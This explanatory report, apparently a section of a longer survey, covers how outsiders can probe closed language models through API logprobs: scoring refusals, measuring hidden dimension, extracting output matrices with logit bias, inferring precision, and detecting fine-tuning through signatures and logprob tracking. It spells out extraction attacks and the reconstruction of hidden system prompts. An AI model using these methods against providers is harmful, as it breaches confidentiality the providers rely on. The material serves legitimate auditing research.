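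Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested a phrase-based score against a model's full responses. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct respond to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and labelled each full response as a refusal or not. Refusals included responses that redirected the user or declined only part of a request. The model answered 37.3% of the harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of the harmless ones, so a prompt's harmfulness alone did not determine whether the model refused.

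The researchers then used the logprob of "I can't" as the refusal score, combining the versions with straight and curly apostrophes. They say that this phrase accounts for about 88% of the refusals. On a balanced sample, the score had an AUROC of 0.764, which means it ranked a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one about 76% of the time. Chance would be 50%.

This is much worse than Kainan and Zychlinski's results, but the two tests were very different. Habibi and colleagues used one phrase instead of a trained classifier, checked the score against the model's real responses, and included many harmful prompts that the model answered. The last two differences make their test closer to what an outsider would face near the refusal boundary.

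The figure is hard to generalise because Habibi and colleagues report low refusal logprobs even for prompts that the model refused. When they predicted these logprobs from the model's internal activity, the best dividing line between refused and answered harmful prompts was close to −28, a probability below one in a trillion. If "I can't" opens most of the model's refusals, its logprob should be close to 0 on many refused prompts. The paper does not explain this mismatch. The weak result might therefore partly reflect how the researchers measured the logprobs, and the test would be worth repeating on other models before concluding that phrase scores are poor predictors.

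### What the first token misses

A model may decline a request for reasons unrelated to safety. Kainan and Zychlinski removed the accompanying text from some Alpaca instructions, leaving requests such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" without the sentence to translate. The small models could not do these tasks, and their first-token logprobs resembled those of safety refusals. An outsider who counted such requests as near the refusal boundary would mistake incomplete prompts for sensitive ones.

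Instructions in a system prompt can also move the first-token logprobs towards those of the refusal class. Kainan and Zychlinski saw this when they told the small models not to provide a recipe for Black Forest cake and then asked for one. The score measures how likely the model is to decline, whatever the cause.

Developers could remove much of this ambiguity. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained Llama-3 8B to begin every refusal with a special token that has no other use. The probability of that token is a direct refusal score, and the developer can make the model refuse more or less often by changing the probability threshold for producing it. In another version, five tokens stood for different reasons to refuse, including safety and incomplete requests. A refusal token did not guarantee a refusal, so the researchers still had another model judge the full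 responses. A customer would benefit only if the provider trained its model this way and left the special tokens in the list of token probabilities.

The words that make a response a refusal can also come late. In the refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that Howard and colleagues examined most closely, "sorry" was the third token and the decisive word, such as "cannot", was the seventh. The first token was "I", which is little evidence of a refusal by itself. Other responses decline the original request and then offer help with something else. A score based on the opening will also miss what a safe partial answer leaves out.

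Models that reason before answering cause a different problem, because their first token belongs to the reasoning. Kainan and Zychlinski got around this with two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 8B and Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, by inserting an empty reasoning section and reading the next token. The F1 score for refusals was 0.999 for both. However, this measures how the models behave without reasoning, and they may respond differently after reasoning about a request.

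If a customer receives logprobs only for the visible answer, hidden reasoning may already have determined whether the model refuses. Suppose the reasoning leads to a refusal in half of the attempts and to an answer in the other half. Each reading might show a refusal probability close to 0 or 1, and no single reading would show that the request is on the boundary. The customer would have to repeat the request and average the results, so using logprobs would save few requests compared with counting refusals in the text.

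Finally, a provider may train a separate classifier to decide whether to respond to a request, which Jain and colleagues describe as a popular approach. The classifier's decision doesn't appear in the logprobs, so a request could have a refusal score near 0 and still be blocked. A low score shows that the model itself is unlikely to refuse, but a customer has to look at the actual responses to learn what the whole service does.

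### Nobody has yet mapped a closed model's boundary this way

No published study appears to use logprobs to map borderline requests on a closed model. The nearest work, *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), relies on text. It reworded a set of prompts 25 times each and recorded whether GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 refused. GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the 1,625 reworded prompts and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7% of 1,649. But 27.7% of GPT-4o's original prompts had at least one rewording that it did not refuse. A high overall refusal rate can therefore hide many prompts where the wording affects whether the model refuses.

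*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) comes closer to mapping where models start to refuse. Gondil wrote or collected 300 requests at five levels of harm, added two paraphrases of each, and sent them to three closed models (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2) and one open one. The models refused only 0.3% of the requests designed to be borderline but 57% of those in the next level, "likely harmful", so the boundary was at a higher level of harm than he had expected. GPT-5.2 gave mixed results on 75 requests, and the Claude models on 32 to 38.

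Gondil also found that almost no requests had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and he concluded that models are rarely truly uncertain. The study's design cannot support that conclusion, because with three versions of each request and about one response to each, the measured rate could normally be only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Even a request that the model refuses half the time would almost never have had a measured rate between 40% and 60%.

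Counting refusals across paraphrases also mixes the effect of wording with chance. If a model refuses one wording out of three, it might always refuse that wording and never the others, or it might refuse each one a third of the time. First-token logprobs could distinguish these cases because they give a separate probability for each wording.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) describes a method that could be adapted to find where a model starts to refuse. One part of the paper covers harmless requests that models sometimes refuse by mistake. A search program adds features that make a request look more suspicious, checks how often the model answers, and adjusts the number of features until the answer rate is near 50%. For nine open models, the average predicted answer rate of the requests it found was between 48% and 61%.

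The researchers used 40 attempts for each final measurement, which gives a standard error of about 8 percentage points for a request at the boundary. If a closed model returns logprobs, an outsider could replace many of those attempts with a few readings of the log-odds, searching for values near 0. This would work only where the first token reliably predicts the rest of the response, so the outsider would still have to generate some full answers to check.

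## How can an outsider measure a model's hidden dimension?

The hidden dimension, or length of the internal vector, gives a rough idea of a model's size, so developers of closed models often keep it secret. Outsiders can still work it out from the token probabilities of responses on any topic.

### Why logits cannot vary freely

Call the number of tokens in the vocabulary *v* and the hidden dimension *d*. The output matrix *W* then has *v* rows and *d* columns. Multiplying *W* by an internal vector *h* means multiplying each column of *W* by the matching entry of *h* and adding up the results:

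*Wh* = h(1) × column 1 + h(2) × column 2 + … + h(d) × column d

A different prompt gives a different *h*, but the columns stay the same. Every list of logits the model can produce, called a logit vector, is therefore a weighted sum of the same *d* columns. This means that all the model's logit vectors lie in a space of at most *d* dimensions, even if each one contains 100,000 logits.

Finlayson and colleagues call this space the model's image. It is the set of all vectors *Wh*, where *h* can be any internal vector. The image has *d* dimensions unless some column of *W* is a weighted sum of the others, which Carlini and colleagues consider very unlikely.

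A new toy model shows how this works. It has four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2, and the rows of its output matrix are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Three prompts give these logits:

| Internal vector | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (3, 2) | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The last row of logits is the sum of the other two, because (3, 2) is the sum of (1, 2) and (2, 0). Further prompts would add nothing new, since every logit vector of this model is a weighted sum of the top two rows. The logit of token 3 is always the sum of the logits of tokens 1 and 2, and the logit of token 4 is always their difference. The model could therefore never produce the logits 1, 2, 3 and 0, because the fourth would have to be −1.

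Someone who doesn't know *d* can therefore collect logit vectors from different prompts until every new one is a weighted sum of those already collected. The rank of the collection is the number of vectors that were not weighted sums of earlier ones. If *H* is the matrix of internal vectors for all the prompts, the collected logits are the product *WH*. The rank of *WH* cannot exceed *d*, and it equals *d* if both *W* and *H* have rank *d*. The outsider needs at least *d* prompts, varied enough for the internal vectors to span all *d* dimensions.

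An outsider can measure the hidden dimension from the logits of only part of the vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues point out that any set of more than *d* tokens will almost always give the same rank as the full vocabulary. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, about 5,000 tokens are enough, which avoids 95% of the work.

### From logits to logprobs

Customers receive logprobs, which equal the logits minus a number that differs between prompts. The number is 3.42, 3.14 and 5.19 for the toy model's three prompts. Because 3.42 and 3.14 do not add up to 5.19, the logprobs do not add up in the way the logits did:

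| Internal vector | Logprobs | Centred logprobs |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −2.42, −1.42, −0.42, −4.42 | −0.25, 0.75, 1.75, −2.25 |
| (2, 0) | −1.14, −3.14, −1.14, −1.14 | 0.50, −1.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| (3, 2) | −2.19, −3.19, −0.19, −4.19 | 0.25, −0.75, 2.25, −1.75 |

For every token, the logprobs in the top two rows add up to about 1.4 less than the logprob in the last row. The outsider can remove this difference by centring each row, which means subtracting the row's mean from every entry. The top two centred rows then add up exactly to the last centred row.

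Centring works because subtracting a number from every logit lowers the mean by the same number, so the centred logprobs equal the centred logits. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, write this as follows, with *C* standing for the matrix that subtracts the mean:

*C* × logprobs = *CWh*

The centred logprobs are therefore weighted sums of the *d* columns of *CW*, so the proof for logits applies to them too. Centring removes one dimension if the model's image contains a vector with the same value for every token, and none otherwise.

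An outsider who has logprobs for only some of the tokens can instead subtract their mean, or the logprob of a single chosen token. Any of these subtractions cancels the number that differs between prompts. An outsider normally can't recover that number, but Chen and Gong (2026) did so in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, using rounding effects that arise when an interface adds a logit bias.

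### Finding the drop

With real logprobs, a new vector is never exactly a weighted sum of earlier ones, because rounding and other noise change every value slightly. The outsider therefore uses singular value decomposition, which finds a set of perpendicular directions and orders them by how far the collected vectors extend along each one. The singular values measure these extents. If the vectors fill only *d* dimensions, exactly *d* singular values are above 0.

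The singular values of the toy model's three centred vectors are 4.00, 2.12 and 0, so *d* is 2. An error of 0.01 in one logprob of token 1 would raise the last value from 0 to about 0.005, still several hundred times smaller than 2.12. In practice, the outsider finds the largest ratio between one singular value and the next and counts the values before that drop.

Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, there was no drop in the singular values, because each additional prompt added a direction. Beyond 2,048, more prompts added only negligible singular values. Their estimates were exact or off by one for five of the six open models they tested.

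The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden dimension of 768 but gave an estimate of 757. At the model's normal numerical precision, its internal vectors used only 757 directions. When the researchers ran it at higher precision, the other 11 appeared, with much smaller singular values. The method therefore measures how many dimensions a model noticeably uses, which can be slightly fewer than it has.

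Errors can also raise the estimate. If the outsider combines outputs from two versions of a model, or if a bug corrupts some outputs, those vectors will lie outside the image and add extra directions. Noise is less serious if it is small compared with the weakest real direction, because its singular values will still fall below the drop.

### Rebuilding a full vector from a short list

These calculations need the logprobs of thousands of tokens for each prompt, far more than an interface lists at once. The outsider can use logit bias to bring a few tokens into the list, then repeat the request with other tokens until they have collected them all.

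The bias also changes the probabilities of all the other tokens, so the outsider needs a reference token *R* that stays in the list without a bias. The most likely token is a good choice. Let z be a token's original logit, and let y be the logprob that the interface returns after adding a bias of *B* to token *i*. Let S be the logarithm of the sum of exponentials after the bias. Then:

y(i) = z(i) + B − S

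y(R) = z(R) − S

Subtracting the top equation from the bottom one removes S:

y(R) − y(i) = z(R) − z(i) − B

Adding B to both sides gives the difference between the original logits:

z(R) − z(i) = y(R) − y(i) + B

Carlini and colleagues print this equation with −B instead of +B. This is presumably a misprint, because their own definition of the biased logprob leads to +B, as does the derivation above. In the earlier example of adding 5 to "Sorry", with "Sure" as the reference, +B gives −2.185 + 0.185 + 5 = 3, the true difference between the two logits, while −B would give −7.

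An interface that returns five logprobs per query can show the reference token and four biased tokens at a time, so covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. To measure only the hidden dimension of a model with *d* = 4,096, an outsider could collect logprobs for 5,000 tokens on each of 5,000 prompts. This takes about 6 million queries, though each can be as short as a one-token prompt and a one-token response.

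Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries further by making each response longer. They gave one token such a large bias that the model wrote it over and over, and four other tokens a smaller bias that kept them in the list. Each repetition lengthened the text before the next token, and the longer text worked as a new prompt with its own internal vector, so one query could provide measurements for many prompts.

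An outsider can recover five logits per query instead of four by not using a reference token. However, the biased tokens then take up nearly all the probability, and the calculation depends on the tiny remainder, where rounding errors matter most. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, logits recovered with a reference token agreed with the true ones to an average of 23.0 bits, compared with 11.5 bits without one. The method without a reference token also needed more queries in practice, because the researchers had to repeat some measurements.

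Variation between repeated requests is another difficulty. Finlayson and colleagues treated each response from OpenAI's models as coming from one of several fixed versions of the output. They kept two unbiased tokens in every list. The bias does not affect the gap between these two tokens, so the researchers used the gap to identify which version had produced each response and avoid mixing measurements from different versions. Reserving two places for unbiased tokens leaves only three for biased tokens in a list of five. With four versions, collecting the whole vocabulary for one prompt takes about 133,000 queries instead of 25,000.

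Once an outsider has measured the image, obtaining each later vector takes far fewer queries. In the toy model with two dimensions, the logits of tokens 1 and 2 determine those of tokens 3 and 4. In a real model, about *d* logprobs determine all the others. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that a full vector then takes about 800 queries for a model with 4,096 dimensions and a top-5 list.

### The dimensions and output matrices of OpenAI's models

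With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues measured the hidden dimensions of five models that were available on 1 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that all five results were exactly right. The researchers published the results for three older models, which OpenAI had since retired, but withheld the other two at the company's request.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the output matrix |
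|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI's confirmation is the strongest evidence that the method works on closed models. Researchers doing this kind of work can usually check their results only on open models, and have to assume that closed models behave the same way.

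For ada and babbage, the researchers also recovered the output matrix itself, at a total cost of less than $20. They could do so only up to an unknown linear transformation, because different matrices can produce the same logits. In the toy model, for example, doubling the first column of *W* and halving the first entry of every internal vector leaves all the logits unchanged. In general, for any invertible matrix *G*:

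*Wh* = (*WG*)(*G*⁻¹*h*)

An outsider can recover *WG* for some unknown *G*, but cannot tell from the outputs which version of the weights the developer uses. With OpenAI's cooperation, the researchers compared their results with the real weights. With the best-fitting *G*, the typical error was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. In their tests on open models, randomly initialised weights differed from the real ones by about 0.02.

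The singular values also indicate that ada and babbage use LayerNorm. Models usually rescale the internal vector before multiplying it by the output matrix, and LayerNorm, a common method for this, also subtracts the mean of the vector's entries. This removes one dimension, which a fixed offset then restores. Carlini and colleagues canceled the offset by subtracting the average logit vector from all the others. The number of dimensions then fell by one for both models, as expected with LayerNorm.

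The output matrix is only the last layer of the network. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers, whose calculations are not simple multiplications. They also saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last layer. They considered the result important mainly because nobody had previously extracted exact information about a deployed model of this kind.

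### The disputed dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo

Finlayson and colleagues independently measured another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in February 2024. They collected nearly 6,000 output vectors and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th, but they published a guess of 4,096 for the hidden dimension.

The researchers guessed 4,096 because developers have traditionally chosen powers of two for the hidden dimension, and 4,096 is 2 to the power of 12. They suggested that errors in their own code or in OpenAI's service had raised the count. If 504 of their vectors were corrupted, for example, a model with 4,096 dimensions would appear to have 4,600. They did not report finding such vectors.

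The guess depends on hidden dimensions being powers of two, but some are not. The confirmed dimension of babbage-002 is 1,536, and two LLaMA models have dimensions of 5,120 and 6,656. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates hidden dimensions to within 23% on average from single logprobs, without logit bias. It describes a looser convention, in which dimensions are almost always multiples of powers of two, and rounds its own estimates to multiples of 128.

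*Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, a reply on the discussion site LessWrong, proposes 4,608 instead. This number lies within the measured range and, as 9 × 512, fits the looser convention. It would also suit the A100, a common AI chip at the time, which divides large matrix multiplications among 108 processing units. Because 108 is divisible by 9, a dimension divisible by 9 can make the division more even. The reply gives about even odds that 4,608 is correct.

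Of the two proposals, 4,608 fits the measurement better because it does not require assuming that hundreds of vectors were corrupted. Later papers by members of the same research group also give figures closer to the measurement than to the published guess. The 2025 paper by Finlayson and colleagues lists 4,650 as an upper limit, and *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses about 4,600. Even the upper limit is not quite certain, since GPT-2 Small shows that a model can have more dimensions than it noticeably uses.

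OpenAI could settle the question by confirming the model's hidden dimension, as it has for two other versions. Until it does, the evidence supports a figure of roughly 4,600 rather than exactly 4,096.

The choice between these numbers has only a modest effect on estimates of the model's size. The LessWrong reply gives a rough formula for the number of parameters, which are the weights and other numbers that training adjusts:

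parameters ≈ 10 × number of layers × d²

For Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096, this gives 5.4 billion parameters, somewhat below the 7 billion in the model's name. With the same number of layers, a hidden dimension of 4,608 would give 6.8 billion. The number of layers is usually secret too, so Finlayson and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with known models. Most models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 have about 7 billion parameters, and they inferred that GPT-3.5 Turbo probably uses a similar number for each token. Its total could be several times higher if it is a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token.

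### What 20 logprobs show about numerical precision

Token probabilities from a single query, without logit bias, can also show how precisely a model's software stores its logits. A number format that uses fewer bits saves memory and time but leaves larger gaps between the numbers it can represent. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, showed how to find the format of the logits.

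Suppose a number format can represent only multiples of 0.25, and a model's top three logits are 3.25, 2.50 and 1.75. If the software subtracts 3.813 from each, the customer receives logprobs of −0.563, −1.313 and −2.063. None of these is a multiple of 0.25, but the customer can search for a number, such as 3.813, that makes them all multiples when added to each. The same principle applies to real formats, although their gaps are much smaller and widen as the numbers get larger.

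With 20 logprobs, a coincidence is unlikely. If a more precise format were in use, about half of that format's values would also fit a grid with gaps twice as wide. For any given shift, the chance that all 20 logits would fit the wider grid is about one in a million.

The researchers used this method to distinguish four formats: FP32, BF16, FP16 and FP8. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, BF16 and FP16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. They found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used FP32 logits, while the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. Google's Gemini 2.0 also used FP32 logits. Other parts of these models may use different formats.

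Precision isn't directly connected to safety training, but it can complicate measuring that training's effects. If a provider switched to a less precise format, the logprobs of refusal openings could shift slightly without any new training. An outsider who checked the precision before and after could recognise that the switch might explain the shift.

### What the model image can show about safety training

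The hidden dimension reveals nothing directly about safety training, because ordinary fine-tuning leaves it unchanged.

In the two-dimensional toy model, if token 2 is "Sorry" and safety training changes the internal vector for a harmful request from (2, 0) to (1, 2), the probability of "Sorry" rises from 4% to 24%. The output matrix has not changed, so the hidden dimension is still 2 and both logit vectors lie in the same image. Even an outsider who measured the image perfectly would learn nothing from it about this training.

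An outsider can learn more than the hidden dimension from full logprob vectors. Nazir and colleagues prove that the logprobs of about *d* tokens are enough to recover the internal vector behind them, up to an unknown linear transformation. Howard and colleagues found that in open models, a simple classifier can predict refusals from internal activity before the model writes anything. A linear classifier works equally well after an invertible linear transformation, so an outsider could try to study a closed model's refusals by training one on recovered vectors.

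However, the final internal vector may contain less information about refusals than the activity in earlier layers. Recovering it also takes about 216 queries per prompt, given a top-20 list and a hidden dimension of 4,096. The outsider could instead use those queries to sample responses and count the refusals. The classifier would therefore be most useful for comparing prompts that the model refuses almost always or almost never, where counting reveals little.

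Nazir and colleagues used the recovered vectors to reconstruct hidden prompts. They trained a separate model to infer a prompt from the vectors for successive tokens of the response. Given the vectors for 64 tokens, it exactly reconstructed 51% of a set of test prompts given to Llama 2 Chat, an open model. Reconstructing a hidden system prompt could help an outsider judge whether a refusal comes from the prompt's instructions or from safety training.

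The image itself is most useful for detecting later changes to a model. In the toy model, twice the logprob of token 1 always equals the sum of the logprobs of tokens 3 and 4, because twice the row (1, 0) equals the sum of the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Customers could check this rule from logprobs alone. If further training changed token 4's row to (1, −0.9), the two sides would differ by 0.2 for the internal vector (1, 2), and a customer who knew the rule would see that the output matrix had changed.

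A real model's outputs satisfy thousands of such rules, and even a small update to the output matrix can break them. Finlayson and colleagues tested this with copies of Pythia-70M saved at different points in training. An output from one copy lay in that copy's image but not in the images of the copies saved just before and after it. The image can therefore serve as a signature of a particular version of a model.

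This signature is easy to forge, because anyone who has measured the image can make up logprobs that fit it. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) describe a stricter test. Most models rescale the internal vector to a nearly fixed length before multiplying it by the output matrix, which confines the logits to the surface of a many-dimensional ellipse within the image. In tests on open models, this surface distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the copy saved just before it. They estimate that collecting enough outputs to find GPT-3.5 Turbo's ellipse would cost more than $150,000, and computing the ellipse from those outputs would also be impractical with known methods for models of that size. An outsider could therefore apply this test only if the provider disclosed the ellipse.

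Forgery is less of a concern when an outsider is checking whether a provider has changed its own model, and the ordinary image is enough if the update affected the output matrix. But the outsider must have measured the image before the update, because the provider may not keep the old version available.

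## Can outsiders detect fine-tuning and tell what kind it was?

An outsider who has measured a model's image can test later outputs against it. If new outputs no longer fit, the output matrix has changed. If they fit but the logprobs have moved, the cause lies elsewhere, either in the earlier layers or in hidden text that the provider adds to the prompt. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) used this reasoning to link what an outsider observes to the likely kind of update:

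| Logits | Image | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Different | Same | New hidden prompt, or fine-tuning of part of the model |
| Different | Changed in a few dimensions | Low-rank update |
| Different | Changed throughout | Fine-tuning of the whole model |

A new hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that doesn't change the output matrix *W*, changes only the internal vector *h*, so the logits stay in the same image. To check a new logit vector, the outsider finds the weighted sum of old logit vectors closest to it and measures the remaining distance. For a vector inside the image, that distance is almost zero.

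Finlayson and colleagues compared saved copies of Pythia-70M from different stages of pretraining, which adjusts the whole model. Their test therefore supports the link between a thoroughly changed image and training the whole model, but it gives little evidence about the other kinds of update or about safety training.

### A signature in the order of the tokens

In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) tested a model before and after post-training. They used only the order of the tokens, from most to least likely, and not their probabilities.

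The two-dimensional toy model shows why the order alone can identify an output matrix. The logit of token 3 is the sum of the logits of tokens 1 and 2, and the logit of token 4 is their difference. Token 1 ranks above token 3 only if token 2's logit is negative, and token 3 ranks above token 4 only if token 2's logit is positive, so the model can never rank these tokens in the order 1, 3, 4. If training changed token 4's row from (1, −1) to (0.9, −1), that order would become possible. For example, the internal vector (30, −1) would give tokens 1, 3 and 4 the logits 30, 29 and 28.

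A model can produce only a tiny share of all possible rankings of tokens by probability, and small changes to its output matrix change which rankings it can produce. In one experiment, researchers took 100 full rankings from a copy of Pythia-70M saved late in training, then trained the model for one more step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001. The updated model could not have produced any of the 100 rankings.

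A larger test used one ranking from Olmo 3 8B, an open model, to check whether the post-trained Instruct version could have produced the same ranking. The top 2,481 tokens were enough to rule that out. Post-training had therefore changed Olmo's output matrix, and an outsider with long enough lists could have noticed, though a list of 20 tokens is far too short for this test. But post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions and write in a certain style, and the changed signature does not show which part of the training was responsible.

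Quantisation, which lowers the precision of the weights, also changes the ranking signature, but the guide to update types has no row for it. If a provider rounds the output matrix to a less precise format, its image changes slightly in every direction, and an outsider who relied on the guide would mistake this for fine-tuning of the whole model.

### Recognising low-rank updates

In a low-rank update (usually called LoRA), the developer leaves a weight matrix unchanged and trains a small correction to add to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices *A* and *B*, so an output matrix *W* becomes *W* + *AB*. The number of columns in *A* is the update's rank *r*, which is often as low as 8 or 16. Training the correction takes far fewer computing resources than adjusting every weight.

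Finlayson and colleagues proposed looking for this pattern in outputs from before and after an update, but they left the algorithm to future work. Yang and Wu (2024), in *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, describe a simpler test, which counts the dimensions that the old and new images fill together. After the update, a logit vector is:

(*W* + *AB*)*h* = *Wh* + *A*(*Bh*)

This is a weighted sum of the *d* columns of *W* and the *r* columns of *A*. The two images together therefore fill at most *d* + *r* dimensions, whereas those of two unrelated models would normally fill about 2*d*. Yang and Wu used Gemma, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, so a rank-16 update can raise the total to at most 2,064, compared with about 4,096 for an unrelated model of the same size.

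Yang and Wu wanted to help developers recognise stolen models, so they assumed that the tester has the original output matrix. An outsider who measured the image before the update could run the same count, because it requires no other information about *W*. Noise is the main obstacle, since a small correction produces small singular values, which can be indistinguishable from rounding errors in an interface's logprobs.

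A bigger gap in the guide is that developers choose which matrices to update, and they often choose only those in the attention layers, where the model combines information from different tokens. Such an update leaves the output matrix and the image unchanged, whatever its rank. An outsider would see different logits but the same image, which is also what they would see if the hidden prompt had changed. An outsider using the guide can therefore recognise a low-rank update only if it includes the output matrix, and a developer could retrain a model's refusals without changing that matrix.

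### Signatures that are hard to forge

The ellipse described by Finlayson and colleagues (2025) is harder to forge than the image because determining it takes roughly *d*²/2 full output vectors, instead of about *d*. They estimate that collecting these vectors would cost about $1,000 for OpenAI's small babbage-002 and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. The time needed to compute the ellipse from the vectors grows with the sixth power of *d*, so the larger model would take thousands of years with the methods they tried.

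Forgery is difficult only for outsiders, because the provider knows the ellipse. The researchers suggest that the law could require providers to give the ellipse to a trusted third party. If a user complained about a harmful response and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check whether the response's logprobs lay on the ellipse. The check would require only one complete logprob vector, not the prompt or the rest of the weights.

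The ranking signature has a stronger guarantee. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues prove that finding an output matrix that can produce a given set of rankings is at least as hard as any problem in NP, a class that includes many problems with no known fast solution. Such proofs concern the worst case, so the researchers also tried to forge a small random matrix with 128 rows and 64 columns. They could rarely fit more than about 50 rankings, and a forged matrix that fit 48 could not produce any of 2,000 further rankings from the original.

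An outsider cannot conclude from a valid signature that a model's safety behavior is unchanged. The image and the rankings depend only on the output matrix, and the ellipse depends on that matrix and the rescaling step just before it. A new system prompt or an attention-only update that made the model refuse far less often would leave all three unchanged.

### Tracking the logprobs of a single letter

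Checking the image takes hundreds of queries per prompt and a working logit bias. An outsider who only wants to know whether anything has changed can compare a few short lists of logprobs from different dates, a method Chauvin and colleagues (2025) call logprob tracking.

They send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the list of top logprobs. They repeat this several times, because the logprobs vary slightly between identical requests, and send another batch of requests later. If a token appears in some lists but not in others, they fill each gap with the lowest logprob in that list, since the missing token cannot be more likely than that. They then average each token's logprobs within each batch. The test statistic *S* is the average size of the change across all *n* tokens:

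*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |average after − average before|

Suppose the toy model with the tokens "Sure" and "Yes" returns two logprobs per request, and the outsider makes three requests on each date:

| Token | Before | After | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | −0.43, −0.44, −0.45 | −0.46, −0.47, −0.48 | 0.03 |
| Yes | −1.40, −1.44, −1.48 | −1.16, −1.20, −1.24 | 0.24 |

Here *S* is 0.135. Chauvin and colleagues use a permutation test to judge whether chance could explain this value. They mix the requests from both dates, split them at random into two equal groups, and recalculate *S*. If the model has not changed, the dates are arbitrary labels, and many random splits should give an *S* as large as the real one. The p-value is the share of random splits with an *S* at least that large.

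There are 20 ways to assign six requests to two dates, three to each. Only the real assignment and the one that swaps the dates give 0.135, so the p-value is 2/20, or 10%. This is too high to rule out chance, even though the values from the two dates do not overlap for either token. With ten requests on each date, there would be 184,756 possible assignments, and an equally clean separation would give a p-value of about 0.00001.

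The prompt "x" is unrelated to the change the outsider is looking for. The method works because training usually adjusts weights throughout the network, and those weights affect the response to every prompt. When Chauvin and colleagues compared 16 prompts, the longest, at 33 tokens, did only about one percentage point better than "x".

### How small a change the method can detect

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They took five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 altered versions of each, 290 in total. Some had ordinary or low-rank fine-tuning on 1 to 512 examples. Others had a share of their weights removed or random noise added to the weights. They mixed their test prompts with other traffic to reproduce the noise of a real service.

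They compared logprob tracking with two methods that use only text. One measures accuracy on 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. The other is model equality testing, which compares 50-token responses to 25 prompts. In this table, the AUROC shows how well each method ranks changed models above unchanged ones, and the costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices:

| Method | AUROC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
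|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap widely, so the overall scores do not establish that logprob tracking is more accurate. It clearly costs less, by a factor of more than a thousand compared with either alternative. It was also better at detecting the smallest changes. It reliably detected, at an AUROC of 0.9, the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, compared with about 6% for the algebra questions and about half for model equality testing.

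Ordinary fine-tuning was detectable after one step on one example, but low-rank fine-tuning was much harder for all three methods to detect. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to the smaller size of the low-rank updates. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, 256 steps of low-rank training moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary training. They used the same very small learning rate for both, and a developer who trained more aggressively would leave a larger trace. Their low-rank updates also changed only the attention layers, so measuring the image would not have detected them.

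All the fine-tuning in TinyChange used ordinary conversations between people and GPT-4, which the researchers chose because they are realistic and hard to detect. The benchmark shows that logprob tracking can detect small amounts of training in general, but it includes no models that differ only in their safety training. Safety training would also change the weights, so it should be detectable if the updates are large enough.

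### Four months of hourly checks

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers, sending "x" every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 |
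| OpenAI | 19 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 |

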